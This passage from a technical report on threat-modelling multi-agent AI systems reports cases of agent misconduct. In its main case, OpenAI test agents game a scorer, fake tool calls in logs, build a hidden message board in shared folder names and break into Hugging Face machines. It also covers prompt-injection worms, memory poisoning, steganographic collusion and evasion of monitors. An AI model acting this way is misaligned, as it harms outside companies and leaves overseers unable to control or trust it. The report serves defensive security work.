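Honest errors persist in the same way. Many agents condense recent notes into lasting summaries, and a summary can keep a wrong price but omit the page it came from. Chu also describes drift, in which no single note is false. For example, if the search agent mostly visits expensive sellers, the memory may gradually make high prices look normal. A shared store also helps agents coordinate, because one agent can leave a request for another that hasn't started yet.

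Attackers don't always need direct access to the memory. In MINJA, a 2025 attack that Chu cites, an attacker who could only send ordinary queries got false entries into an agent's memory in 98.2 per cent of attempts. That figure measures only how often the entry was stored, and using a stored entry to cause harm later is harder.

The defence A-MemGuard stores a new entry only if several sources agree on it. Chu reports that it stopped more than 95 per cent of attacks and reduced throughput by about 15 per cent. It needs more than half of the sources to be honest, so a seller with fifteen false identities could outvote the real ones. Its protection against delayed attacks is also hard to judge, because none of the ten security benchmarks Chu compared tests an attack across sessions.

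### A simple model of spread

Suppose a compromised agent sends its text to k other agents, and each of them falls with probability p. The average number of agents that it compromises directly is:

R = kp

Each compromised agent compromises R more on average. If R is below 1, the average total number of compromised agents, including the first, is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R). If R is above 1, the outbreak may still die out by chance, but otherwise it keeps growing until it runs short of uncompromised agents.

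| k | p | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Two agents in all, on average |
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | Dies out about 32% of the time |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Ten agents in all, on average |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 agents in all, on average |

The 32 per cent is the chance, q, that an outbreak dies out. Each of the five contacts either resists, with probability 0.7, or is infected with probability 0.3 and starts a branch that dies out with probability q. So q = (0.7 + 0.3q)⁵, and the solution below 1 is about 0.32.

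These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real system. The model also assumes that agents fall independently, that every agent has the same k and p, and that the network is so large that the text rarely reaches an agent it has already compromised. Real networks of agents break these assumptions in ways that matter:

- Agents that run on the same model may react to the same text in the same way. If one falls, most of the others may too.
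- Some agents have far more contacts than others. A supervisor with 100 workers would compromise ten of them on average even if p were only 0.1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a security review of 15 academic designs for trading agents, notes that in networks with a few very well-connected members, the threshold for a lasting outbreak falls towards zero.
- Agents may read the same note many times. If each reading is a separate 10 per cent chance, an agent that reads a note 20 times has an 88 per cent chance of falling. With five readers, R rises from 0.5 to 4.4.

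The purchasing system has only four agents, and one false note in the shared memory can reach them all in a single step, so the model is of little use inside the company. It is more useful for the wider market, where the search agent talks to many sellers' agents and each of those agents talks to other buyers.

### Self-replicating prompts in experiments

Researchers first showed in 2024 that text could spread between agents in this way. In Morris II, an email contained a prompt that made an AI email assistant leak data and forward the prompt to other assistants. Prompt Infection showed a similar spread among the agents of a single system. In another early experiment, which Chu cites, an attack that started with one manipulated image reached more than a million image-reading agents. The measurements from these experiments are now out of date because the models are several generations old.

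*AgentWorm* (2026) tested newer systems by running self-spreading attacks on agents that used five different models. It concluded that current agent systems have all the features such a worm needs. It also explains that its success rates might not carry over to real use, because the tests used fixed attack texts and default settings. In a real channel, other messages may distract the model from the attack, and people may notice a strange request and step in.

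*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studied spread across different platforms. It found that an agent's ability to carry the worm depended on where the worm's text appeared in the model's input, and that permission to read can be more dangerous than permission to write. Security engineers protecting data from tampering usually expect the reverse. In the purchasing system, hostile text reaches the payment agent through its permission to read the shared memory, but a reviewer might worry most about what the agent can write there.

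Together, the experiments show that self-replicating prompts work, but they don't give values of k and p for any company's network. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* reports that defences lower p, the chance of success at each step, without bringing it to zero. It also reports that attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90 per cent for most of them. An attacker can therefore raise p by rewriting the text, while ordinary code can fix k, the number of agents that each agent may contact. This is a reason to rely more on limiting k than on lowering p.

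Ten of the 15 trading designs pass free text between agents. If the agents exchanged only numbers and fixed codes, a prompt could not copy itself from one agent to another, though a false number could still spread.

### When honest agents repeat an error

A false number can spread without an instruction, because agents normally use one another's results. If each agent in a chain of ten passed on a figure correctly 98 per cent of the time, the last would pass on the right figure only about 82 per cent of the time.

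*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) adds that each handover can remove the evidence that would expose a mistake. Its experiments included the widely used coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The paper concludes that a system's safety depends largely on the safety of its weakest model, so testing only the supervisor reveals little about the safety of the whole system.

Chu makes a common recommendation, which is to run agents on models from different developers, since a prompt that compromises one may fail on another. This can slow a self-copying compromise, but it may also add a weaker model whose errors the other agents accept. The company would therefore have to test each model on its intended job, and not add models for variety alone.

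*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* recommends passing the original material along with each agent's output. This would help the supervisor find a misread price but also put the seller's text back into the supervisor's input. The search agent could instead send the price with a reference to a saved copy of the page. A person or a separate program could then check the price against that copy without showing the page to the supervisor.

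### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

These cases support a more general argument that testing agents singly can't establish that a system of them is safe. Chu's survey contains most of its premises:

1. A test of a single agent covers that agent's inputs, reasoning and actions.
2. Some harms depend on how agents are connected, such as who gives orders to whom and who reads which memory.
3. A check can't respond to an attack that changes nothing the check reads.
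4. Therefore a system may be unsafe even though every agent in it has passed its own tests.

Chu states the third premise formally. He divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, the memory, the tools and the coordination between agents, and writes Rᵢ for the information at layer i. Take a defence d that reads only Rᵢ and an attack a that enters only through Rⱼ, where the two layers' information doesn't overlap. Then:

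Pr(detecting or blocking a with d) = Pr(detecting or blocking a without d)

The proof is that the attack changes nothing in Rᵢ, so the defence receives the same input with or without it. However, an attack that enters through one layer can reach others. When an agent reads a false note in memory, the note becomes part of the model's input, and any payment that follows shows up at the tool layer. Chu's help-desk attack crosses layers in this way. His result holds only while the attack doesn't affect what the defence reads, so a check on payments could still catch an attack that began in memory.

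The result also concerns layers, while the conclusion concerns combinations of agents. Two other papers close that gap. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that individually harmless agents can be harmful together, as the pairs of skills illustrated. For example, an agent that can only edit supplier records and another that can only pay listed suppliers could together pay a stranger. The paper calls its counterexample intentionally minimal and notes that a diagram linking capabilities only in pairs can't represent it.

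*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. It constructs two families of agents, α and β. Each agent is safe alone on every input, but the pair αᵢ and βⱼ is unsafe exactly when i = j.

A list of approved agents therefore can't separate the safe pairs from the unsafe ones. α₁ is safe with β₂, and α₂ is safe with β₁, so a list that allows both pairs must include all four agents. It would then also allow α₁ with β₁, which is unsafe. Both papers prove that such combinations can exist, which is enough to support this conclusion, but they don't estimate how often ordinary agents combine badly.

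Strict limits on each agent's actions, such as the approved list of accounts, might still bound the harm. The proofs don't contradict this, since the company can also block a forbidden result by withholding one of the capabilities that result requires.

The reply works well for harm from a single action, but less well for harm that adds up across many actions. Ten agents that may each spend €500 can together spend €5,000. Chu uses the term "semantic privilege escalation" for a series of authorised actions whose combined effect goes beyond what the owner intended to allow. To prevent it, the company has to limit the total as well as each action, using software that records what all the agents do. These limits also have to hold under attack, and some failed to do so in July 2026.

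### The Hugging Face incident

That month, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker directed them. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account published the same day, was written by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

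OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. But they all got software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory, and some discovered that they could leave messages there in folder names.

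About 1,200 agents used this message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI's tests included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production machines by using credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and exploiting weaknesses in the company's software.

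The agents in this incident also amplified an error. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this nonexistent check because they kept passing the mistaken belief to newcomers.

The agents developed a hierarchy. One agent sent about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that were using the board before the attack took part in it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but wanted to help the shared effort and their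 "peers".

The R = kp model fits this poorly, because a discovery didn't have to travel from agent to agent. One agent posted working credentials to the board, and hundreds could read them. When a reset erased an agent's recent memory, its messages stayed on the board, where it and other agents could still find them.

Clearing the store didn't end the behaviour either. OpenAI took an earlier board offline on 5 July, and agents built a new one three days later. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication, and thinks this made the model more likely to come up with a message board. The tendency could therefore remain in the model after OpenAI had deleted every message.

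Both accounts have limits. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they call these agents often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but the investigators write that nothing important to their conclusions was removed without disclosure. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the history of missed warnings rests mainly on OpenAI's own report.

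### What a threat model would have had to include

OpenAI's report suggests several entries for a threat model of the test. For each of them, some evidence existed before the July runs began.

| Entry | Evidence before 7 July |
|---|---|
| The package service is a channel between agents | Agents had left notes for one another there since May |
| OpenAI's own agents may attack the systems around the test | Agents gained administrator rights over the service on 26 June |
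| An impossible task may push an agent to look for another route | An agent with an impossible task tried to break through the service on 8 May |
| Outside companies may suffer harm | Agents had already used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May |
| Someone must have the duty and the power to stop a run | Responders linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |

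OpenAI found some of this evidence only in retrospect, and its leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood what the messages meant. Still, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them, and the alert of 27 June supports that conclusion.

An older technique could have revealed the channel. Hernan and colleagues required every data store in a diagram to have a reader. A diagram of OpenAI's test might show thousands of separate sandboxes, but if each one can read from and write to Artifactory, the diagram must also show a path between every pair of agents.

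A team could have asked what the agents would be able to reach if the service failed, even though nobody yet knew about the specific flaw that let them reach the internet in July. After the earlier compromise, OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and removed a shared password from new runs. But the service still connected the sandboxes to other systems, so another flaw could reopen that route.

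A larger group of agents is more likely to find such a flaw. If one agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, 1,000 agents working independently have a 63 per cent chance that at least one does, and that agent can then share the discovery with the rest on a message board. This is the main weakness in the argument that strict limits will contain the harm, since many agents can search for a flaw in whatever enforces the limits. METR thinks even long-running single agents probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did, though it couldn't determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

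### Segmentation

Segmentation divides a system into parts that can't reach one another freely. It limits k, so it works even if the agents are easy to mislead. In the model above, cutting k from five to two at p = 0.3 turns an outbreak that usually grows into one that averages 2.5 agents.

Any division between agents has to cover the services they share. OpenAI's agents had separate sandboxes, but Artifactory connected them. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment and now requires two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk agents. It hasn't banned communication between agents, because it also trains models to divide work through an official tool.

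The purchasing company could give each purchase its own memory and let the payment agent read only the supplier records. A false note would then affect only one purchase. But the agents would lose lessons from earlier orders, such as which sellers deliver late, unless a person or a fixed program copied those facts into a separate record.

### Rate limits

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* recommends limiting fan-out, the number of agents one agent can message. This lowers R. Limiting how often an agent sends messages may only slow the spread, which helps only if someone uses the delay to intervene. If each compromised agent still reaches the same five others eventually, R stays at 1.5 and the tenth round adds about 58 agents on average, whether a round takes a minute or a day.

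The Hugging Face figures also show how hard it is to choose a limit. More than 70,000 messages and files from 1,200 agents over about five days come to roughly 12 per agent per day, which wouldn't look excessive for an agent working on a difficult task. A limit on the service's total traffic would more likely have raised an alarm. Heavy use by agents had already made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July.

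For the purchasing system, a daily limit on total spending would be more useful than a limit on messages, because it would cap the loss from many small orders even if nobody noticed the pattern.

### Detection on the graph of interactions

A monitor can also look for unusual connections between agents. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SentinelAgent*, represent a system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. They first draw the connections that the design allows, then record the ones that occur while the agents work. The monitor looks for problems at three levels:

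- a node, such as an agent that uses a tool outside its role;
- an edge, such as a message that changes a task's details without authority;
- a path, such as a series of acceptable steps that leads from a seller's page to an unsafe payment.

A path through the graph can reveal problems that a review of single agents would miss, and it helps an investigator find every decision that relied on a false note. SEAgent, the access-control system that Ji and colleagues tested, applies fixed rules to a similar graph. In SentinelAgent, which He and colleagues developed, a language model judges what is abnormal, so it can respond to situations that no rule describes, but hostile text might mislead it too. They assume that nobody has compromised the monitor. They tested it on an email assistant and Magentic-One, but two case studies can't establish how often it would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

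The graph also has to include the channel the agents actually use. If OpenAI had monitored only its official collaboration tool, it would have found no connection between agents that were writing to one another in folder names. Artifactory's records would have shown many agents reading what others had written.

Agents may also hide information in ordinary-looking messages. Chu argues that the amount they can hide grows with the message's length and the number of wordings that seem natural. At two bits per token, a 200-token message could in theory conceal 400 bits, enough for a bank account number. One detector Chu describes separated collusion from normal behaviour perfectly on familiar schemes but did much worse on new ones.

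Detection also depends on accurate logs. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained tool calls that agents had successfully faked, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but neither resolves the difference. A monitor should therefore take its data from the network and the shared services, and store it where the agents can't write.

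It isn't always necessary to look at the whole graph. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own estimate, made afterwards, but it is plausible because many agents wrote openly about cheating and attacking. Such a monitor would have much less to find if each agent took a harmless-looking step.

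The purchasing company can start with something simpler than an AI monitor. Its four agents have few legitimate connections, so ordinary code can check each message and memory access against an approved list and block any that are not on it. This would stop the document agent from sending orders directly to the payment agent, but it would not stop the search agent from sending the supervisor a false price, because that route is approved.

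## A threat model worked from diagram to ranked list

The purchasing company now has a long list of threats, from false bank details in the shared memory to sellers that keep their prices high. It still has to find the threats it has overlooked, decide which to deal with first and judge what risk will remain. With MAESTRO, a team examines a system layer by layer. To build an attack tree, the team starts from one harm and works backwards. A program generates an attack graph by combining facts about the system.

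### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang created MAESTRO after reviewing six older methods. He found all of them useful, for example PASTA for ranking threats by their effect on a business and LINDDUN for its focus on privacy, but thought none dealt adequately with agents that act unpredictably and interact. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists typical threats for each.

| Layer | What it contains | One of Huang's threats |
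|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language models | A hidden trigger changes how a model behaves |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and document stores | Someone alters stored data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Software for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Machines and cloud services | An attacker moves from one part of the infrastructure to another |
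| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitors | An attacker falsifies monitoring data to hide an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to every other layer | An attacker evades an AI security agent |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Users, applications and other agents | False reviews promote a malicious agent |

A team first assigns the parts of its system to these layers, then looks for threats within each layer and threats that cross several. It rates each threat's likelihood and impact, plans and implements controls, and keeps the model up to date.

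In Huang's example of a threat that crosses layers, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent, puts malicious data in its data store (layer 2), and so corrupts the model's next update (layer 1). Three specialists who each reviewed one of these layers could miss the chain.

Such chains don't need an attacker. The *Case Studies* in an online MAESTRO playbook, which is based on OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems, describe an agent that handles expense claims. The agent's model invents a rule, a document search returns text that seems to support it, and the agent approves a claim it should have refused. The playbook presents this as a plausible scenario, not a recorded incident. Its threat numbers differ from OWASP's after T15, so its T16 (inconsistent decisions by a model) is not OWASP's T16 (protocol abuse).

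The playbook expands Huang's steps into ten phases. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* starts with the business context, then covers the architecture, the adversaries, the trust boundaries and the movement of assets before identifying threats. According to the playbook's *Overview*, all this is probably excessive for a single call to a model that has no tools, memory or autonomy.

MAESTRO is good at exposing a neglected part of a system, such as the logs. It helps less with paths between agents, because each layer can include parts of several agents. All four agents in the purchasing system have parts in layers 1 to 4, so a false message from the search agent to the supervisor may stay within one layer. Huang covers some of these cases separately, under patterns such as a hierarchy in which an attacker takes over the top agent. But he gives no procedure for listing every chain, so a team could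 fill in all seven layers and still miss the most important chain.

The team therefore still needs a data-flow diagram. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, explains that agents fit such diagrams badly because one agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an outside actor at once. Bishop Fox expects teams to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO, and to treat agents as they would a potentially disloyal employee.

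### Attack trees and MATRA

An attack tree has a harm at the top, and its branches are the steps that could cause it. At some points any one of several steps is enough, while at others the attacker needs all of them. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, combine such trees with an established NIST procedure for assessing risk. Their method has four stages:

1. The team draws a data-flow diagram and lists the assets.
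2. The system's owner rates the harm if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The team keeps only adversaries and accidents that could realistically cause that harm.
3. For each serious harm, the team draws a tree. Below the harm are the objectives an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each objective, then the concrete routes in this system, such as a support email.
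4. The team rates each route's likelihood as low, moderate or high, and calculates the risk.

The rating for a route depends on whether the adversary has the necessary skill and whether existing controls would stop the attempt. For an accident, the team uses the likelihood of the fault itself instead of the adversary's skill. The ratings then combine as follows:

- likelihood of an objective = the highest rating among its routes, because an attacker can choose the easiest;
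- likelihood of the harm = the lowest rating among its objectives, because all of them must succeed;
- risk = likelihood × impact, where low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3.

Van hamme and colleagues applied this to an invented but realistic user of OpenClaw, a developer who runs an online booking service alone. The agent answers customers' emails, runs commands and can query the live customer database. The researchers identified seven assets and nine harmful scenarios, eight of them with high impact, and worked out three in detail.

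| Harm | Source | Risk by default | Control | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of customer data | A malicious customer | 9 | A sandbox without network access | 9 |
| Theft of customer data | A malicious customer | 9 | The same sandbox, plus a list of permitted email recipients and removal of suspicious links from the agent's output | 3 |
| Heavy queries disrupt the service | A competitor | 9 | Limits on queries | 3 |
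| Corrupted booking records | An accident | 6 | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't reduce the risk of data theft. An attacker has to mislead the agent and then get the data out. The sandbox closes only some of the ways out, so the developer also needs the other two controls. The researchers left the likelihood of misleading the agent at high throughout, since the agent is supposed to read customers' emails. The whole reduction from 9 to 3 comes from making it harder to get the data out.

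The records can be corrupted without an attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent drops the word "unpaid". It cancels paid bookings too, and the payment software tries to refund them. The researchers suggest read-only access, which would prevent this but would also stop the agent from doing what the developer asked. They also suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes final, which keeps the task possible.

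The score of 6 is also debatable. The owner rated the impact of accidental damage to these records as moderate, but the method uses the highest rating from any source, which here is "high". With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4. A team should check such choices before comparing scores only a point or two apart.

Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the likelihoods are based on expert judgement and that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact. They have demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent and expect it may need extensions to show how an attack spreads between agents.

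### Attack graphs

An attack tree drawn by hand contains only the routes the team thought of. To compute an attack graph instead, the team describes the system as facts and the possible steps of an attack as rules, and a program applies the rules until they produce no new facts. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (2025) explains that the output of MulVAL, a widely used program of this kind, shows exactly which facts and rules lead to a compromise.

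Three rules are enough for a simple version of the purchasing system. The sign ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and".

```
exposed(Agent)    :- reads(Agent, Source), hostile(Source).
hostile(Store)    :- writes(Agent, Store), exposed(Agent).
atRisk(Agent, Tool) :- exposed(Agent), holds(Agent, Tool).
```

Suppose a seller's page may be hostile, the search agent reads it and writes to the shared memory, and the payment agent reads that memory and holds the bank credentials. The search agent is exposed under the first rule, so the memory is hostile under the second. The payment agent is then exposed under the first rule because it reads the memory, and the bank credentials are at risk under the third.

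The company might respond by cutting the payment agent off from the memory. If it deletes that link from the program's facts and runs the program again, the result still shows the credentials at risk, because the supervisor reads the memory and writes the payment agent's orders. The program would also find routes that start with an invoice or with the text on a delivery label, and a tired team could easily miss one of these.

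*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to systems of agents and tries it on two small applications. One is an email assistant with a supervisor and four workers that fetch, sort, prioritise and answer messages. In the attack, a first email gets the assistant to reveal its instructions. A second looks urgent enough to reach the agent that writes replies, which then sends the attacker details of confidential messages. ATAG's graph contains both leaks and the steps that lead to them.

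ATAG scores a path by multiplying the scores of its steps, and where several steps lead to the same point, it uses the highest score. This treats the steps as independent, and the result can be badly wrong if they aren't. The graph also depends on rules that Gandhi and colleagues wrote by hand for the attacks they demonstrated, using a database of 44 known weaknesses. Both test applications ran on GPT-4o mini. The tests show that the method can represent such attacks, but not that it would discover a new one.

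Language models can also draft the trees. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code and produces threats, attack trees and suggested controls. Across seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models rated the threats, trees and controls between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accepted only 29 per cent of the system's matches between attack steps and catalogued techniques. When the same model was given a single request instead, the panel accepted 63 per cent of the matches, but the output covered fewer threats. *ThreatForest* requires an expert to review the output, and checking 240 steps could take a small company longer than drawing one good tree.

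| Method | What it helps a team find | What the team could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Parts of the system that nobody has examined | The exact path between two agents |
| Attack tree | The steps that one serious harm depends on, and where a control would stop it | Harms that nobody placed at the top of a tree |
| Attack graph | Paths through many connections, including those left after a change | Anything the facts and rules don't describe |

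### The purchasing system's assets and boundaries

The company's most obvious assets are its money, bank credentials, supplier records and confidential documents. It also has to protect the shared memory, the logs and the manager's attention, because the safety of the money depends on them. Its data-flow diagram contains the following flows, each with a check the company could make.

| Flow | Trust boundary | Check |
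|---|---|---|
| Staff to supervisor | Between a person and the company's system | Login, and the user's own spending limit |
| Sellers to search agent | Between outside and inside | Only prices, quantities and item numbers go further |
| Suppliers' documents to document agent | Between outside and inside | Account numbers must match the supplier records |
| Skill to document agent | Between a stranger's instructions and the company's agent | A pinned version, and no internet access |
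| Scanner to supervisor | Between a device and the company's system | A signature, and only an order number and quantity |
| Agents to shared memory, and back | Between agents that read outside text and agents that don't | A record of where each note came from |
| Supervisor to payment agent | Between an agent without bank credentials and one with them | The limits of the user and the task |
| Supervisor to manager | Between a model's description and a person's decision | Payment details taken directly from the records |
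| Payment agent to bank | Between inside and outside | A list of permitted payees |
| Agents to logs | Between the agents and the evidence about them | Agents can add entries but not change them |

Kong and colleagues sort agents' communication into three kinds: with users, with other agents and with the environment, which includes tools and data. The team can check its diagram against these. If the team had marked only the company's outer edge, it would have covered the environment and some of the users, but not the order from the supervisor to the payment agent.

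Another useful check is to ask what happens before and after the purchase. Aviv and colleagues divide an AP2 payment into five phases. The first sets up identities and keys before any purchase exists, and the last preserves the records for disputes. The purchasing team's diagram mostly covers the purchase itself and omits an important earlier step, the process for adding a new supplier to the records. Anyone who can influence that process can influence every later check that relies on those records.

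### Threats in each layer

The team now goes through MAESTRO's layers. The table gives one threat for each layer, with the nearest codes from OWASP's seventeen threats and its agentic Top 10.

| Layer | Threat to the purchasing system | OWASP codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The search agent's model follows an instruction on a seller's page | T6, ASI01 |
| 2. Data operations | A false bank account enters the shared memory | T1, ASI06 |
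| 3. Agent frameworks | A new version of the invoice skill changes account numbers | T17, ASI04 |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | An intruder copies the payment agent's credentials from its machine | T3, ASI03 |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The logs don't show where a bank account came from | T8 |
| 6. Security and compliance | The manager approves a payment because of a misleading summary | T15, ASI09 |
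| 7. Agent ecosystem | An impostor's agent poses as a known supplier | T9, ASI07 |
| Several layers | A seller's text leads to a false note, a payment order and an approval | T6, T1, T2, T15; ASI01, ASI06, ASI02, ASI09 |

Some of these placements are arguable. The manager's approval is in layer 6 because it is a security control and no other layer fits it better, but Huang's examples for that layer mostly concern AI agents that provide security, and the manager is a person.

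The team then writes a full record of each threat using the playbook's *Templates*, which include the layers, the OWASP code, the STRIDE category, how an attacker gets access, how difficult the attack is, and its severity and likelihood. The team also draws a tree for the threat that crosses several layers. That threat depends on a series of events, which would make it hard to judge from the record alone, and it could cost the company the most.

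### A tree for a fraudulent payment

The harm at the top of the tree is a stranger receiving the company's money. All the probabilities below are invented and cover one year. The tree treats any hostile text that arrives that year as a single attack.

- A stranger receives the company's money, which requires all of the following:
  - Injected text arrives by at least one route:
    - a seller's page (0.2)
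    - a skill (0.05)
  - The payment agent complies (0.5)
  - The manager approves (0.4)

The tree leaves out invoices and delivery labels to keep the arithmetic short. If the two routes are independent, the probability that neither brings hostile text is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so the probability that text arrives is:

1 − 0.76 = 0.24

The attacker then needs both the payment agent and the manager:

0.24 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048

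The company would therefore have a 4.8 per cent chance of losing money this way in a year. Now suppose ordinary code refuses any payment to an account that is not on a list of permitted payees, and this cuts the payment agent's compliance from 0.5 to 0.05:

0.24 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0048

The list reduces the risk to a tenth of what it was. The tree doesn't set compliance to zero, because an attacker might get an account added to the list or take over one already on it.

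Such lists have done well in a large test. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) took 4,371 attacks from a public contest, with a $6,500 prize pool, in which people tried to make a simulated bank's agent send money where it shouldn't. It replayed them on 14 models, with and without a check by ordinary software between the model and the payment tool. In the settings that allowed some recipients and forbade others, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

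The runs with the check came from only 790 contest sessions, so the true failure rate could be as high as 0.38 per cent per session. Uchibeke's company also develops the specification that the check follows, though he has released the data. His test used a list that was correct by design, but a real company would have to keep its list correct itself.

His results don't provide a better figure for compliance than the tree's 0.5. The undefended agents paid a forbidden recipient in 0.18 per cent of runs, but the attackers spoke to the payment agent directly. In the purchasing system, the order comes from the company's own supervisor, which the payment agent has more reason to obey.

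### When two controls share their information

The calculation so far assumes that the manager judges the payment independently. But the manager reads a summary written by the supervisor, and in this attack the supervisor has already accepted the false account. The summary will probably describe a routine payment to a known supplier. Suppose the manager approves such a request with probability 0.9. Without the list of payees, the total becomes:

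0.24 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.108

This is more than twice the first result, although the attacker has gained no new ability. Multiplication is still correct if each probability takes the earlier events into account:

P(fraud) = P(text arrives) × P(agent complies | text arrives) × P(manager approves | text arrives and agent complies)

The vertical bar means "given that". The mistake was to use 0.4, the chance that the manager would approve a fraudulent payment after seeing sound evidence, even though the attack had corrupted the evidence.

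Without a manager, the probability would be 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.12. A manager who relies on the summary therefore stops only one fraud in ten, while a manager with independent evidence stops six in ten, even though the company has the same control on paper in both cases.

Two controls that rely on the same information can fail together, so a second manager who reads the same summary would not help much. The payee list has the same weakness if the supervisor can update it from the shared memory, because the false account would then be on the list too. Aviv and colleagues address this problem for AP2 by requiring each party that verifies a payment to make its own checks and not rely on another party's assurance. The purchasing company can apply this requirement by filling both the manager's screen and the payee list from supplier records that no agent can change.

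The scoring rules in ATAG and MATRA handle this tree differently. The rules are meant for other kinds of score, so the table shows only how they behave.

| Rule | First calculation | With the payee list | Without the list, manager relies on the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, as above | 0.048 | 0.0048 | 0.108 |
| Likeliest route, then multiply (ATAG) | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Likeliest route, then take the lowest figure (MATRA) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

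MATRA's rule gives the same result whether the manager approves with probability 0.4 or 0.9, because neither is the lowest figure in the chain. A team that used only this rule would not notice that the approval had become almost useless. But teams that multiply the probabilities instead can easily add several weak controls and wrongly conclude that together they make fraud very unlikely, a mistake the rule avoids.

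### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The total of 10.8 per cent is not reliable enough to give the company's directors as a measure of the risk. Nobody knows the probability of hostile text on a seller's page, and multiplying guesses makes them look scientific without making them more accurate.

However, the company mainly needs to know which control to introduce first, and that answer may hold over a wide range of guesses. Suppose the team can say only this much:

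| Event | Lowest guess | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text arrives on a seller's page | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Hostile text arrives in a skill | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The payment agent complies, without a payee list | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The payment agent complies, with a payee list | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| The manager approves | 0.2 | 0.95 |

Without the list, the total could be anywhere from 0.7 to 35 per cent, a more than fiftyfold difference. The team may still want to compare the list with another control, removing the outside skill. At worst, the list cuts compliance only from 0.3 to 0.1, which leaves a third of the risk. Removing the skill helps most when each route has a probability of 0.1. It then cuts the chance that text arrives from 0.19 to 0.1, which leaves 53 per cent of the risk. The list is therefore the better choice for this threat throughout these ranges.

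Other comparisons are less clear. Giving the manager independent evidence might cut approvals from 0.95 to 0.2, leaving 21 per cent of the risk, which is less than the list would leave at its worst. With the original figures (0.9 and 0.4), it would leave 44 per cent and the list would leave 10 per cent. The team can't rank these two controls reliably, so it should introduce both or measure one of the uncertain figures, for example by giving the manager test requests with false account numbers.

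Even measured figures can be misleading when averaged. In Uchibeke's test, two of the 790 sessions accounted for half of the payments to forbidden recipients. An average over all attackers would badly understate the danger from the few who found a method that worked.

Using ranges doesn't correct a tree with the wrong structure. If the team had assumed the manager was independent and used a range of 0.3 to 0.5, it would never have considered 0.9. Leaving out a route causes a similar error. If hostile text also had a 0.1 chance of arriving in an invoice, the probability of arrival would rise from 0.24 to 0.316. The team also can't use a ranking to decide whether the company should let agents make payments at all, because that depends on how much risk remains.

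### The ranked list

The team can now score its main threats before and after controls. The scores use MATRA's 1-to-9 scale, and the ratings behind them are again invented.
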